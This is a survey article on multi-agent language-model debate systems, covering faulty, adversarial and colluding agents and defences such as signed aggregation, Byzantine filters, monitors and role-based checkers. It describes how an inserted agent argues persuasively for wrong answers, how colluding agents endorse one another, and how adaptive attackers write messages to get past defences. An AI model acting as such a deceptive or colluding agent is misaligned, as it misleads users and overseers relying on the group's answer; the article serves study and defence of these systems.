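# Conflicting and adversarial agents in multi-agent language-model systems, and signed aggregation as a defence

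## Agents, messages and the ways of combining answers

A multi-agent language-model system puts one question to several agents, which are different language models or copies of the same one, lets them read one another's replies, and combines those replies into a single answer. Each agent has a role and a prompt, receives messages, and produces an answer with reasons. Developers build such systems because several attempts at a problem can explore more approaches than one, and because one agent may catch another's mistake. Most designs assume that every agent is trying to answer correctly. If an agent errs persistently or deliberately argues for a wrong answer, the exchange of messages can spread its error to the others. Signed aggregation, one family of defences against this, labels the relation between two agents or two replies as support or contradiction and uses these labels in weighting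 each reply.

### One question, five agents

Suppose a shop cuts a price by 20 per cent and then raises the reduced price by 20 per cent. Compared with the original, is the final price (A) 4 per cent higher, (B) the same, (C) 4 per cent lower or (D) 20 per cent lower? The right answer is C, because 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96.

Five agents first answer alone. Agents 1, 2 and 3 do the multiplication and choose C. Agents 4 and 5 reason that equal percentages cancel and choose B. Each agent then receives the other four replies, with their reasons, and answers again. Agent 4 accepts the multiplication and switches to C, while agent 3 accepts the cancelling argument and switches to B. The final vote is three to two for C, so the system returns C. This invented example follows the conventional procedure described in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026): agents reason independently in the first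 round, read everyone's replies critically in later rounds, and decide by majority vote at the end.

The communication graph is the record of which agents receive messages from which others. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, write the process as

$$R_i^{(t)} = \{\, y_{j,t-1} : j \in N(i) \,\}, \qquad y_{i,t} = D(x;\, R_i^{(t)})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $N(i)$ is the set of agents whose replies agent $i$ can see (its own included), $R_i^{(t)}$ is the bundle of replies from the previous round, and $D$ is the step in which the model reads the bundle and answers again. When all five agents see each other's replies, they exchange 20 messages per round. In a star, where four agents exchange messages only with a fifth at the centre, they exchange eight. An agent whose replies no other agent sees cannot persuade the others, though its vote may still count.

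### Three ways to reach one answer

Aggregation is the rule or model that turns the agents' answers into one. The simplest rule is a majority vote over the first, independent answers. A common variant weights each vote by the agent's stated confidence. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) reports a comparison in which this variant did slightly better than a plain vote once the stated confidence had been calibrated, or adjusted to match how often the agent is right. Without calibration, the weights can make the result worse. If the three agents that chose C state confidences of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, and the two that chose B both state 0.9, B wins by 1.8 to 1.7.

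Debate followed by a vote applies the same count after agents have revised their answers over one or more rounds. Revision can spread a good argument, but it can also spread an answer just because it is popular. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) cites earlier work in which agents in the minority tended to conform to the majority whether or not the majority was right.

The third option is to give all the replies to a language model, which writes the final answer. Mixture-of-Agents combines the replies of all its agents with the original question and passes the combined text to the next layer of models. *Graph-of-Agents* (Yun, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes this design and tries to improve on it. Another example is an adjudicator, a model that reads the competing answers and evidence and then decides. It can choose a minority answer that has the better argument, but it can also accept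 a bad argument, and no other vote then corrects the error.

Choi and colleagues compared a plain vote, debate followed by a vote, and a central agent that merged the replies in each round. They used five copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on seven benchmarks. The plain vote averaged 76.9 per cent, while debate averaged 73.8 after two rounds and 70.5 after five. The central agent stayed between 65.5 and 66.7, and a single agent averaged about 72. Much of the gap came from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99 per cent, two rounds of debate 76 and the central agent 43. Debate did slightly better than the vote on professional medicine. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the vote's lead over debate on grade-school mathematics shrank to less than a point. These results support keeping the plain vote as a baseline, but they are weak evidence of how a much stronger adjudicator would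 do.

Choi and colleagues also offer an explanation for why debate adds so little. They model an agent's belief as a count for each option, and each reply the agent reads adds one to the count for the option it gives. An agent with counts of 3 for the right option and 2 for a wrong one has a belief of 0.6 in the right option. If it reads five replies, each with a 0.6 chance of being right, the expected new counts are 6 and 4, and the belief is still 0.6. The belief may rise or fall in an individual debate, but its expected value stays the same. This result depends on the agent's neighbours being, on average, as likely to be right as the agent. If one of the five always gives the wrong option, the expected addition for the right one falls from 3 to 2.4, and the expected belief falls to 0.54 after one round.

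### Kinds of trouble

Agent 5's message defending B reads the same whether the agent made an ordinary mistake, is a weak model that makes mistakes all the time, or is defending B because someone told it to.

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) distinguish faulty agents from adversarial ones. A faulty agent follows the protocol but produces wrong or noisy replies because of limited ability or internal error. An adversarial agent departs from the protocol, and may give wrong answers deliberately or send different messages to different neighbours. Lee and colleagues count both as Byzantine, the distributed-computing term for a participant that may behave in any way, because the other agents cannot tell them apart. They define every non-adversarial agent as honest, including faulty agents, which may correct their answers after reading better replies.

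*SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) describes a typical adversarial agent in a debate as one that picks a wrong answer and tries to persuade the others to accept it. In *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026), such an agent sees only the messages and decisions that reach it as an ordinary member, but it knows the number of agents, the communication graph, the rules of the exchange and the other agents' system prompts. It also has transcripts of earlier sessions. It cannot access the other models' weights or internal states, and it controls only its own message and declared answer.

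Colluding agents back the same wrong answer and support one another. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) describes how this threatens debate as a safety method, since agents that are supposed to expose each other's errors may act as one collective agent with an aim other than truthful argument. In the shop example, agents 4 and 5 could agree on B beforehand and praise each other's reasoning. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and writes its messages accordingly. If the defence gives more weight to agents that agree with others, the attacker will agree with everyone on unimportant points and dissent only on the one that matters.

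| Source of trouble | Aim | Knowledge | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest disagreement | The right answer | The question and the messages received | Its own reply |
| Faulty agent | The right answer, which it often misses | The same | Its own reply |
| Single adversarial agent | A wrong group answer | Also the protocol, perhaps the others' prompts and past transcripts | Its own reply and stated confidence |
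| Colluding agents | One shared wrong answer | Also each other's identity and plan | Several replies and votes, and mutual endorsement |
| Adaptive attacker | A wrong group answer | Also the defence and how it treats messages | One or more replies, written to get past it |

A defence that works against one type of attacker may fail against another. In most of Lee and colleagues' tests, the adversary replays stored answers from a weaker model and claims complete confidence in them. Their defence, a Byzantine-tolerant filter in which each agent scores its neighbours' replies and drops the worst, largely preserved the accuracy of the strong honest agents. Ju and colleagues tried the same filter against an insider trained to persuade, and the other agents' accuracy fell from 68.3 to 36.8 per cent. The two studies also used different models and questions, so the type of attacker may not explain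 the whole difference in results. Even this insider was not adaptive, because Ju and colleagues did not retrain it against the filter. They left coordinated insiders to future work.

### Measures

The basic measure is accuracy with and without bad agents, which has two versions. Per-agent accuracy is the share of agents whose final answer is right, and group accuracy is the share of questions on which the combined answer is right. The two are nearly equal in the undefended debates of Ju and colleagues. Without an attacker, 68.9 per cent of the honest agents' answers and 69.1 per cent of their majority decisions were right.

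The agents' average accuracy and the accuracy of their majority answer can also differ widely. Lee and colleagues ran four strong agents, all of which started with the right answer to every question, alongside three adversarial ones, so the starting average over all seven was 4/7, or 57.1 per cent. After six rounds with their filter, the average was 53.3 per cent, but the majority answer was right 93.3 per cent of the time. Anyone comparing papers has to check whether the average includes the attackers.

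A defence may also do harm when there is no attacker. When Ju and colleagues applied the same filter to a game in which agents must agree on a number, the success rate without an attacker dropped from 45.8 to 25.1 per cent. Evaluations should therefore report accuracy both with and without an attack.

Neither figure shows which answers changed. Choi and colleagues call the change from right to wrong subversion and the change from wrong to right correction. If $a$ is the accuracy before the exchange, $s$ the share of right answers that turn wrong and $c$ the share of wrong answers that turn right, accuracy changes by

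$$(1-a)\,c - a\,s$$

In the shop example $a$ is 3/5, $s$ is 1/3 and $c$ is 1/2, so the change is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, although two of the five agents switched. Such cancellation occurs in real runs. Under a rule that trusts self-reported confidence, Lee and colleagues saw the average on one set of mathematics problems fall by 8.7 points, while the strong agents fell from 79 to 48 per cent and the weak ones rose from 25 to 58. To measure how much subversion lowers accuracy, Choi and colleagues ran an artificial version of debate in which an agent that once reached the right answer kept it. This requires the answer key, so no deployed system could do it. After five rounds, accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 96.7 per cent, against 83.3 for ordinary debate and 94.0 for the plain vote.

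Methods that try to identify the bad agent have two further measures. The detection rate is the share of bad agents that the method correctly names, or the share of attacked debates in which it names the right agent. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest agents that it wrongly accuses, or the share of clean debates in which it accuses anyone. *PropGuard* (2026), for example, traces harmful messages back to their source. In one worked case, its list of four suspects included all three attackers and one honest agent, which means full detection with one false alarm.

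The false-alarm rate matters most when attacks are rare. The language-model monitor that Ju and colleagues used identified their trained insider in 13.0 per cent of attacked debates, and it accused some agent in 20.5 per cent of debates that had no attacker. If ten debates in a hundred contained such an insider, the monitor would make about 1.3 correct accusations and more than 18 false ones, so fewer than one accusation in fifteen would be right.

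### The signed graph

The communication graph shows which agents read which others' replies, but not whether those replies are consistent. Weights on its edges help only partly. In the Graph-of-Agents system of Yun and colleagues, each agent divides a total score of 1.0 among the others' replies, and the sum of the scores an agent receives determines how much influence it has on its neighbours. If an agent reads replies from two others with sums of 1.4 and 1.0, their influence on it is 0.58 and 0.42. A low weight reduces a reply's influence, but no weight on this scale can express that one reply contradicts another.

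A signed graph represents support between agents as positive edges and contradiction as negative edges, often with a strength between 0 and 1. In the first round, agents 1 and 2 both multiply and reach C, so the edge between them is positive, say +0.9. Both contradict agent 5, with edges of perhaps −0.8 and −0.7. The product of the three signs is positive, so the triad is balanced in the sense used in balance theory, with agents 1 and 2 in one camp and agent 5 in the other.

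*Conflict-Aware Multi-Agent Reasoning via Signed Graph Modeling* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a less orderly case, in which one reply supports a second, the second supports a third, but the first contradicts the third. The product of the three signs is minus one. A method that followed only the two support links would put all three replies in one group and hide the contradiction. He and colleagues treat this pattern as a reason to recheck one of the judgements, without presuming which is mistaken. They also allow a third label, uncertain, and label a relation as support only when the answers match and the reasoning is compatible.

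The central difficulty is that signs record only whether agents agree, so no calculation on the signs alone can establish which group is right. If B had been the right answer in the example of agents 1, 2 and 5, the same two agents would still agree with each other and contradict the third, leaving every sign and strength unchanged. A signed method therefore needs something more, such as the assumption that honest agents outnumber bad ones and tend to agree on the truth, or a check of the reasoning itself.

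He and colleagues report a case in which support between agents favoured the wrong answer. On one question from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, three agents answered B, G and B, and the correct option was G. The positive edge, which marks support, joined the two B answers, so treating it as a vote would have favoured B. Their system still returned G because a round of cross-examination led one agent to change its answer.

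Agreement that forms during a debate is weaker evidence still. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, compared debating agents with agents that reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. In all three models they tested, debate raised the share of questions on which the whole group settled on the same wrong answer, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. They also estimated how many independent voters three agents are worth:

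$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents' being right or wrong. Three agents that err independently count as three, and three that always err together count as one. On questions where the agents had disagreed at the start, twelve rounds of debate left them worth between 1.02 and 1.07 voters, against 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that had reflected alone. A signed graph drawn at that point would usually show three positive edges, and behind them little more than one opinion.

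## How one agent's wrong message changes the others' answers

In the shop example, agent 3 multiplied correctly, read the argument that equal percentages cancel, and switched from C to B. The system copies the other agents' replies into agent 3's prompt, usually next to its own earlier answer, and the model writes a new reply. The prompt shows which options the peers chose, how many chose each, what reasons they gave and how sure they sounded.

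Agent 3 may have followed the number of peers behind an answer, which is conformity, or accepted their argument, which is persuasion. It may also have changed its answer without any peer influence, as language models often do when prompted to reconsider. Conformity is unlikely here because the four peers split two against two, but in most debates all three explanations are possible.

### Conformity, persuasion and second thoughts

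Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran an experiment to separate these explanations. Five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro without seeing one another's replies. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three conditions, starting each time from its first answer. In one condition it saw no peer replies, in another it saw only the options its peers had chosen, and in the third it saw those options and the peers' reasons.

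This gave 5,200 cases, one for each agent on each disputed question. In 1,923 of them (37 per cent), the agent changed its answer without seeing any peer. In the other 3,277, it kept its answer when alone, but in 960 of these (29.3 per cent) it took a peer's answer once it saw the options. Hao and colleagues call this strict conformity. In another 487 cases, the agent took a peer's answer only when it also saw the reasons, which is the experiment's closest measure of persuasion. A study that counts every change towards a peer's answer as influence will therefore include many changes that agents would have made alone. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its answer alone in 12 per cent of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 74 per cent.

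Many of the switches towards a peer did no harm. The switches turned 295 right answers wrong and 349 wrong answers right, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 316 cases. Among the switches that required reasons, 166 turned a right answer wrong and 146 turned a wrong answer right, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Hao and colleagues used the answer key to control how many of an agent's four peers gave the right answer. The agent was right 5.6 per cent of the time when no peer was right, 14.0 per cent with one right peer, 61.2 per cent with two and 89.2 per cent with three. The largest increase, 47 points, came with the second right peer, when the wrong answer no longer had a majority. An attacker that switches one of two right peers to the wrong answer would reverse that increase.

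In another experiment, Hao and colleagues measured the effect of the argument by having a single peer give a wrong answer and varying what came with it. The 500 cases were drawn from questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the rates below allow a comparison between kinds of message but do not estimate how often agents give way in ordinary debate.

| What the peer sent | GPT-4o took the wrong answer (%) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (%) | Qwen3-Plus (%) |
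|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| The answer and a claim that it is right | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| The answer and generic text that solves nothing | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| The answer and a plausible wrong argument | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

A plausible argument about the question itself was the most effective message against all three models. Compared with a bare claim, generic text made GPT-4o more likely to give way but DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to. The messages with arguments were also longer, which may explain part of their effect. Ko, Shin and colleagues, in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, tested an agent that makes the final decision after hearing its peers. Its accuracy fell when the arguments were longer, when the peers were more capable, and when more of them were adversarial.

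An agent that rarely changes its verdict can influence others without being accurate. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* reports how often each of three models attributed a change in its verdict to another's reasoning. Grok-4.20 revised its verdict in only 1.3 per cent of cases and was among the least accurate of the three, yet Qwen-VL attributed 324 of its changes to Grok-4.20's reasoning. Qwen-VL's explanations of its own changes may be unreliable, but the count is still a reason to doubt that the most influential agent is the most accurate.

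Both conformity and persuasion can remove useful dissent. If only one agent holds the right answer and it switches, no later message argues for that answer, and nothing prompts the others to reconsider. In the logic problems of *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that started in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97 per cent of the time. When the majority was wrong, success depended on whether its members would revise their view after reading the minority's reasons. The loss of dissent may not show up in the final accuracy. Batra and colleagues found that debate increased the share of questions on which every agent gave the same wrong answer. They argue that evaluations should also measure how far the agents' errors depend on one another.

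### Experiments with an inserted adversary

Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, ran an early and much-copied test of a deliberately misleading agent. Each debate had three copies of one model, one of which argued for a wrong answer. The debates ran for three rounds, with the agents answering independently in the first, and ended in a majority vote. The researchers drew 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and ran them five times. The benchmarks were MMLU for general knowledge, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, MedMCQA for medicine and Scalr for law.

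The table shows the accuracy of the two honest agents in the first and last rounds. The last column is the share of their answers that matched the adversary's, averaged here over the four benchmarks.

| Model | MMLU (%) | TruthfulQA (%) | MedMCQA (%) | Scalr (%) | Matching the adversary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61.6 → 33.5 | 55.5 → 28.3 | 53.6 → 30.6 | 53.3 → 32.3 | 23.8 → 59.4 |
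| GPT-4o | 85.0 → 83.5 | 66.6 → 65.3 | 75.7 → 68.9 | 70.0 → 74.9 | 29.7 → 21.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.6 → 27.4 | 48.5 → 33.5 | 43.1 → 15.9 | 46.8 → 28.0 | 19.7 → 58.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 64.6 → 44.7 | 48.2 → 38.5 | 38.0 → 23.6 | 46.1 → 33.4 | 23.0 → 46.5 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 61.4 → 53.2 | 55.2 → 39.3 | 40.3 → 29.1 | 53.4 → 40.3 | 26.5 → 45.5 |

The last column is the closest available measure of the share of honest agents that the adversary persuaded. It rose by 36 points for GPT-3.5 and 39 for Llama 3. These are net figures and include agents that switched to the adversary's answer from another wrong one. The fall in accuracy also includes any harm the two honest agents did to each other.

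The adversary damages the group answer both by casting a wrong vote and by changing the votes of others. Amayuelas and colleagues calculate the damage from the vote alone. If three honest agents are each right with probability $p$, independently of one another, their majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If one of the three agents always votes for a wrong answer, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which has probability $p^2$. With $p = 0.8$, the probability of a correct majority drops from 0.896 to 0.64 even if no agent changes its answer. Persuasion lowers accuracy further. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the vote was right on 55.6 per cent of questions in the first round, which already included the adversary's vote, and on 26.0 per cent in the last.

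GPT-4o appears to resist the attack, but the adversary in its debates was also GPT-4o and often failed to give a wrong answer. On MMLU, the adversary answered 33 per cent of questions correctly in the first round and 16 per cent in the last. The test therefore cannot show whether GPT-4o is hard to persuade or bad at attacking. The drop in the adversary's correct answers also helps to explain why agreement with it fell, since honest agents that were right agreed with the adversary whenever it was right too.

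Amayuelas and colleagues extended the debates on TruthfulQA to as many as nine rounds, and agents that had moved to the wrong answer did not move back. Warning the honest agents that someone might be trying to mislead them helped with some models but not others. An adversary that could choose the best of several arguments did more harm, increasing the fall in GPT-3.5's group accuracy on TruthfulQA from 25.6 to 32.4 points. When the adversary had background text on the question instead, the fall was 23.3 points.

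*When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026, *Scientific Reports*) found losses in a similar range. A single adversarial agent with coherent, confident and misleading arguments lowered overall accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30 per cent. As in the earlier study, neither extra rounds nor simple warnings reliably helped. Kraidia and colleagues also report that retrieved background documents can strengthen the attack, even when the retrieval is poor, because they make a flawed argument look more credible. In the earlier study, however, background text made GPT-3.5's attack slightly weaker and GPT-4o's slightly stronger, so its effect seems to depend on the model and the material.

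### How long the agents hold out

Final accuracy does not show whether an agent gave way at once or only after several rounds. Zhang, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *When Allies Turn Foes*, devised the System Defense Index, or SDI, to measure this. For one question it is

$$\mathrm{SDI} = \frac{T_{\text{first}}}{T+1}\,(1-\mathrm{ASR})$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of the honest agents' answers, over all rounds, that match the adversary's. $T_{\text{first}}$ is the average round in which an honest agent first gives the adversary's answer, or $T+1$ if the attack fails. The calculation leaves out agents whose first answer already matched the adversary's. A system's score is the average over all questions.

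With one honest agent and three rounds, an agent that never gives the adversary's answer scores 4/4 × 1 = 1. If it first gives that answer in the third round, it scores 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.5. If it does so in the second round and keeps giving it, it scores 2/4 × 1/3, or about 0.17, which is the lowest possible score. An agent therefore scores higher for holding out longer, even though its final answer is equally wrong in the last two cases. The index also counts an agent as resistant if it abandons the right answer for a wrong one that the adversary did not propose, so it cannot replace accuracy.

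Zhang and colleagues tested four models over three rounds, in groups of one to five honest agents with one or two adversaries. The tasks were 100 questions from three knowledge benchmarks, 50 long stories that require several steps of reasoning, and 100 items on social bias. In groups of two honest agents and one adversary, the size that Amayuelas and colleagues used, accuracy on the knowledge questions fell between the first and third rounds by 45 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 32 for GPT-4.1-mini, 31 for Llama-3.3-70B and 5 for QwQ-32B. Across most group sizes, the first exchange of replies did more damage than the second.

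QwQ-32B has fewer than half as many parameters as Llama-3.3-70B, so size alone does not explain resistance to wrong messages. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) reports that such models hold their initial beliefs more firmly. They are also far more persuasive when other agents can read their reasoning. A group of reasoning models may therefore be harder to mislead from outside, but more easily misled by an adversarial member that is also a reasoning model.

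The task also affected the result. With one adversary, GPT-4.1-mini had an average SDI of 0.81 on the knowledge questions but 0.67 on the stories and 0.70 on the bias items. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents are less likely to abandon answers based on their own knowledge than answers they must work out from a long text. If so, results from knowledge questions would understate the risk for agents that work with documents.

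Answering independently first gave agents some protection. The lowest-scoring design had agents speak in turn from the start, so some read a peer's answer before forming their own. Scores were highest when all agents answered independently and then read only the previous round's replies. The adversary also did less damage if it joined after the honest agents had reached a consensus. In one case, a misled agent reread the others' replies and returned to the majority's answer. Conformity protected the group from the adversary in that case, but it can only do so when the majority is right.

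Zhang and colleagues also asked agents to double-check their own answers. This improved the average score, but an agent confident in a wrong answer could become harder to correct. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, a team leader discusses a problem with an advisor that gives misleading advice. Whether the leader accepted the wrong solution depended heavily on the wording of its prompt, the task, the number and order of the agents, and even their names.

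### Debate that lowers accuracy without an adversary

Honest agents can mislead one another in the same way. *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small language models as judges, describes a debate between three copies of Qwen3-4B. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.81 per cent for the model alone to 87.04 per cent for the debate, but agents gave up many right answers. When all three copies started with the same correct verdict, the debate stopped there and did no harm. When they disagreed, wrong arguments swayed the correct agent in 35 to 40 per cent of cases.

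The best group of different models in that study reached 84.52 per cent, about three points below Qwen3-4B alone, because weaker agents could persuade the stronger one to abandon a correct verdict. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* reports that accuracy can decline over the rounds even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones. The models often changed right answers to wrong ones, agreeing with a peer's flawed reasoning instead of challenging it.

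Debate improved accuracy in Hao and colleagues' experiment, but much of the improvement required no debate. On the disputed questions, individual accuracy rose from 36.9 per cent to 45.9 per cent after agents read one another's reasons, and to 42.2 per cent when they reconsidered alone. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 76.22 per cent of the time at first and 77.35 per cent of the time after either debate or solitary reconsideration. Compared with reconsideration, debate corrected 107 group answers and made another 107 wrong, while using 57 per cent more tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

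Debate can correct an answer only if some agent has the right one. Among the agents that started wrong and kept their answer when alone, 49.2 per cent had no peer with the right answer, and for 11.3 per cent most peers were right. In this setting, when at least one peer was right, wrong agents adopted the right answer in 33.1 per cent of cases after seeing the options, while right agents moved to a peer's wrong answer in 24.4 per cent of cases. Both figures adjust for how many peers shared the agent's first answer.

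That advantage may still be too small if the agents are accurate to begin with. With $a$ as the starting accuracy, $c$ as the rate of correction and $s$ as the rate of subversion, as before, debate raises accuracy only when

$$\frac{c}{s} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

For debate to break even at the 36.9 per cent accuracy of the disputed questions, $c$ has to be only 0.58 times $s$. At the 87.8 per cent accuracy of Qwen3-4B, it has to be more than seven times $s$, because many more answers start out right and can be changed to wrong ones. This fits the results of Choi and colleagues, in which debate reduced accuracy most on arithmetic, where the plain vote was almost always right. Debate can help most on questions that the agents often get wrong, provided that some of them get each question right and the others can recognise the better argument.

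Weakening the agents' influence on one another does not solve the problem by itself. Hao and colleagues trained a predictor to find the agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer, then prompted the riskiest fifth to think independently. Within that fifth, harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. They also used the answer key to select agents that were right and had kept their answers when working alone. Among the fifth of this group most at risk of being misled, the prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points. No deployed system has the answer key, so they conclude that a practical defence would need a verifier or some other way to tell corrections from errors.

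## How the number and position of bad agents affect the damage

The harm from a bad agent's vote alone, calculated above for a group of three, depends on the number of bad agents and the size of the group. Suppose five agents answer a question with two options, and each is right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which has probability

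$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 = 0.837$$

or 83.7 per cent. Now replace one of the five with an agent that is always wrong. Three of the four honest agents must then be right, and the figure falls to 65.2 per cent, below the 70 per cent of a single honest agent. With two always-wrong agents, all three honest ones must be right, which happens 34.3 per cent of the time. With three, the group never answers correctly.

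If one of the five agents is bad and the user cannot tell which, the vote is still a better choice than an agent picked at random. The vote is right 65.2 per cent of the time, and the random pick is right 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 per cent of the time. With two bad agents, the random pick is right 42 per cent of the time, which is more often than the vote. One bad agent does less damage in a larger group. Replacing one of eleven agents with a bad one lowers accuracy from 92.2 to 85.0 per cent, a loss of about 7 points, compared with 18.5 points in the group of five.

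### Errors that agents share

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that each agent has the same 70 per cent chance of being right on every question. Copies of one model often get the same questions wrong. In the extreme case, five copies are right together on 70 per cent of questions and wrong together on the rest. Their vote is then right 70 per cent of the time, even when always-wrong agents replace one or two of them, because the remaining copies form a majority and always agree. Shared errors remove the gain from voting, but they also mean there are fewer close votes that a bad minority can change.

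Communication changes the agents' accuracy as well as how much their errors overlap. Suppose one of the five is always wrong and the errors of the other four stay independent. If exchanging messages raises the accuracy of those four from 70 to 80 per cent, the accuracy of the majority vote rises from 65.2 to 81.9 per cent. If the bad agent's arguments instead lower the four agents' accuracy to 60 per cent, the vote's accuracy falls to 47.5 per cent.

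Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025), in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, studied voting with no bad agents and no messages between agents, but with damaged questions. They sampled each of six open models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, 25 times on problems from four mathematics benchmarks. They damaged the problems by scattering punctuation through them or replacing words with real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history, and gave every copy the same damaged text. The table shows average accuracy across models and benchmarks.

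| Copies voting | Clean question (%) | Heavy stray punctuation (%) | Misspellings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.8 | 65.2 | 60.6 |
| 5 | 76.0 | 71.8 | 67.4 |
| 10 | 78.9 | 74.7 | 70.2 |

Ten copies reading misspelt questions did slightly better than one copy reading clean ones, but adding copies did not close the gap between clean and misspelt questions, which was 8.2 points for one copy and 8.7 for ten. Independent errors would disappear in a large enough vote, provided each copy was right more than half the time on each question. Alavi and colleagues suggest that the noise pushes all the copies towards the same mistake, although they did not directly measure the correlation between the copies' errors. Even on clean questions, five agents scored 76.0 per cent, compared with the roughly 82 per cent expected from five independent agents with 68.8 per cent accuracy each.

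One of their examples shows how a shared mistake can arise. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18. In the misspelt version, "with four" became "Width four", and the model didn't subtract the eggs used for muffins and answered $26. Other copies would receive the same garbled phrase, so adding voters does not restore the missing information.

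### Chains, hierarchies and fully connected groups

In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. Suppose a writer is right with probability $a$, and a reviewer corrects a share $c$ of wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of right ones. The chain is then right with probability

$$a(1-s) + (1-a)\,c$$

If the writer is always wrong, $a$ is zero and the result is $c$, the reviewer's rate of correction. No other agent supplies an alternative answer. An early error also becomes the starting point for every step after it, so a later reviewer has to question the premise as well as the most recent work.

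Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared chains with two other structures on four tasks: writing code, solving trick arithmetic problems, translating sentences and judging which of two texts was better. They first posted the work in 2024 and mainly tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

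They made agents faulty in two ways. AutoTransform has a language model rewrite an agent's role description so that the agent produces errors itself. The model first works out the agent's task and lists ways to introduce errors that others would miss. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and alters its messages on the way to the others. By default, it replaces a fifth of the lines or sentences in every message with wrong ones. AutoInject therefore controls the amount of error exactly, whereas an agent with a rewritten role sometimes fails to make any.

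| Structure | Systems | Faulty agent | Average drop (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, in which a higher-level agent oversees agents that talk to one another | MAD, AgentVerse | A debater or solver | 5.5 |
| Flat group, in which all agents talk to one another | Camel, SPP | An assistant or programmer | 10.5 |
| Chain | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | The coder | 23.7 |

Averaged over systems and tasks, a group with one faulty agent did worse than a single sound agent, as in the vote calculation. With GPT-4o, a single agent scored 60.5 and a group with no faulty agents scored 65.8. With one faulty agent, the group scored 50.3 under AutoTransform and 57.2 under AutoInject.

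Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer. In MAD, for example, a judge receives answers from two debaters, so a sound answer is still available when one debater is faulty. The chains had only one coder, so the comparison mixes the effect of hierarchy with that of having a second agent do the same work. The systems also differed in their prompts and number of agents. When the researchers repeated the test with Llama-3.1-70B, the hierarchies again lost least. Chains lost far more than flat groups under AutoTransform (61.9 points against 37.8) but somewhat less under AutoInject (35.1 against 40.2).

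A closer comparison used four agents on the arithmetic task, fully connected or arranged as a star with one leader and three workers. The star's score fell from 36% to 30% under AutoTransform and to 28% under AutoInject. The fully connected group's score fell from 28% to 20% and 16%. The task has only 50 questions, so the star lost three and four correct answers, and the fully connected group lost four and six. This is weak evidence that the star is more resilient, though it also scored higher when no agent was faulty.

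Faulty agents also did more damage when their role was to give instructions than when it was to carry them out. In Camel, where a "user" agent instructs an "assistant", code accuracy was 29.3 per cent with a faulty assistant and 25.3 per cent with a faulty user. The assistant's role is to follow instructions, so it is hard for it to reject a bad one. In MetaGPT, accuracy was 26.8 per cent with a faulty coder and 22.0 per cent with a faulty product manager, who sets the requirements. AgentVerse showed a similar pattern with two faulty agents. With AutoTransform, its arithmetic accuracy was 14 per cent when the solver and critic were faulty, and 2 per cent when the solver and planner were.

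Errors did more damage when they were spread across more messages. AutoInject can corrupt 60 per cent of an agent's messages with errors in 20 per cent of the lines, or 20 per cent of its messages with errors in 60 per cent of the lines. Both settings make about 12 per cent of all lines wrong. Average code accuracy was 64.7 per cent without errors, 47.5 per cent when more messages were corrupted, and 53.8 per cent when fewer were. A badly corrupted message is easier to notice, and the other agents then ask for a correction. This sometimes left the code better than before, because the agents fixed an older mistake along with the inserted one.

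### The Challenger and the Inspector

Huang and colleagues tested two remedies on the more vulnerable structures. The Challenger adds text to every agent's role description that allows the agent to dispute the work it receives. Many agents know enough to spot an error outside their own task, but their prompts cover only that task. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message, then checks and corrects it before passing it on.

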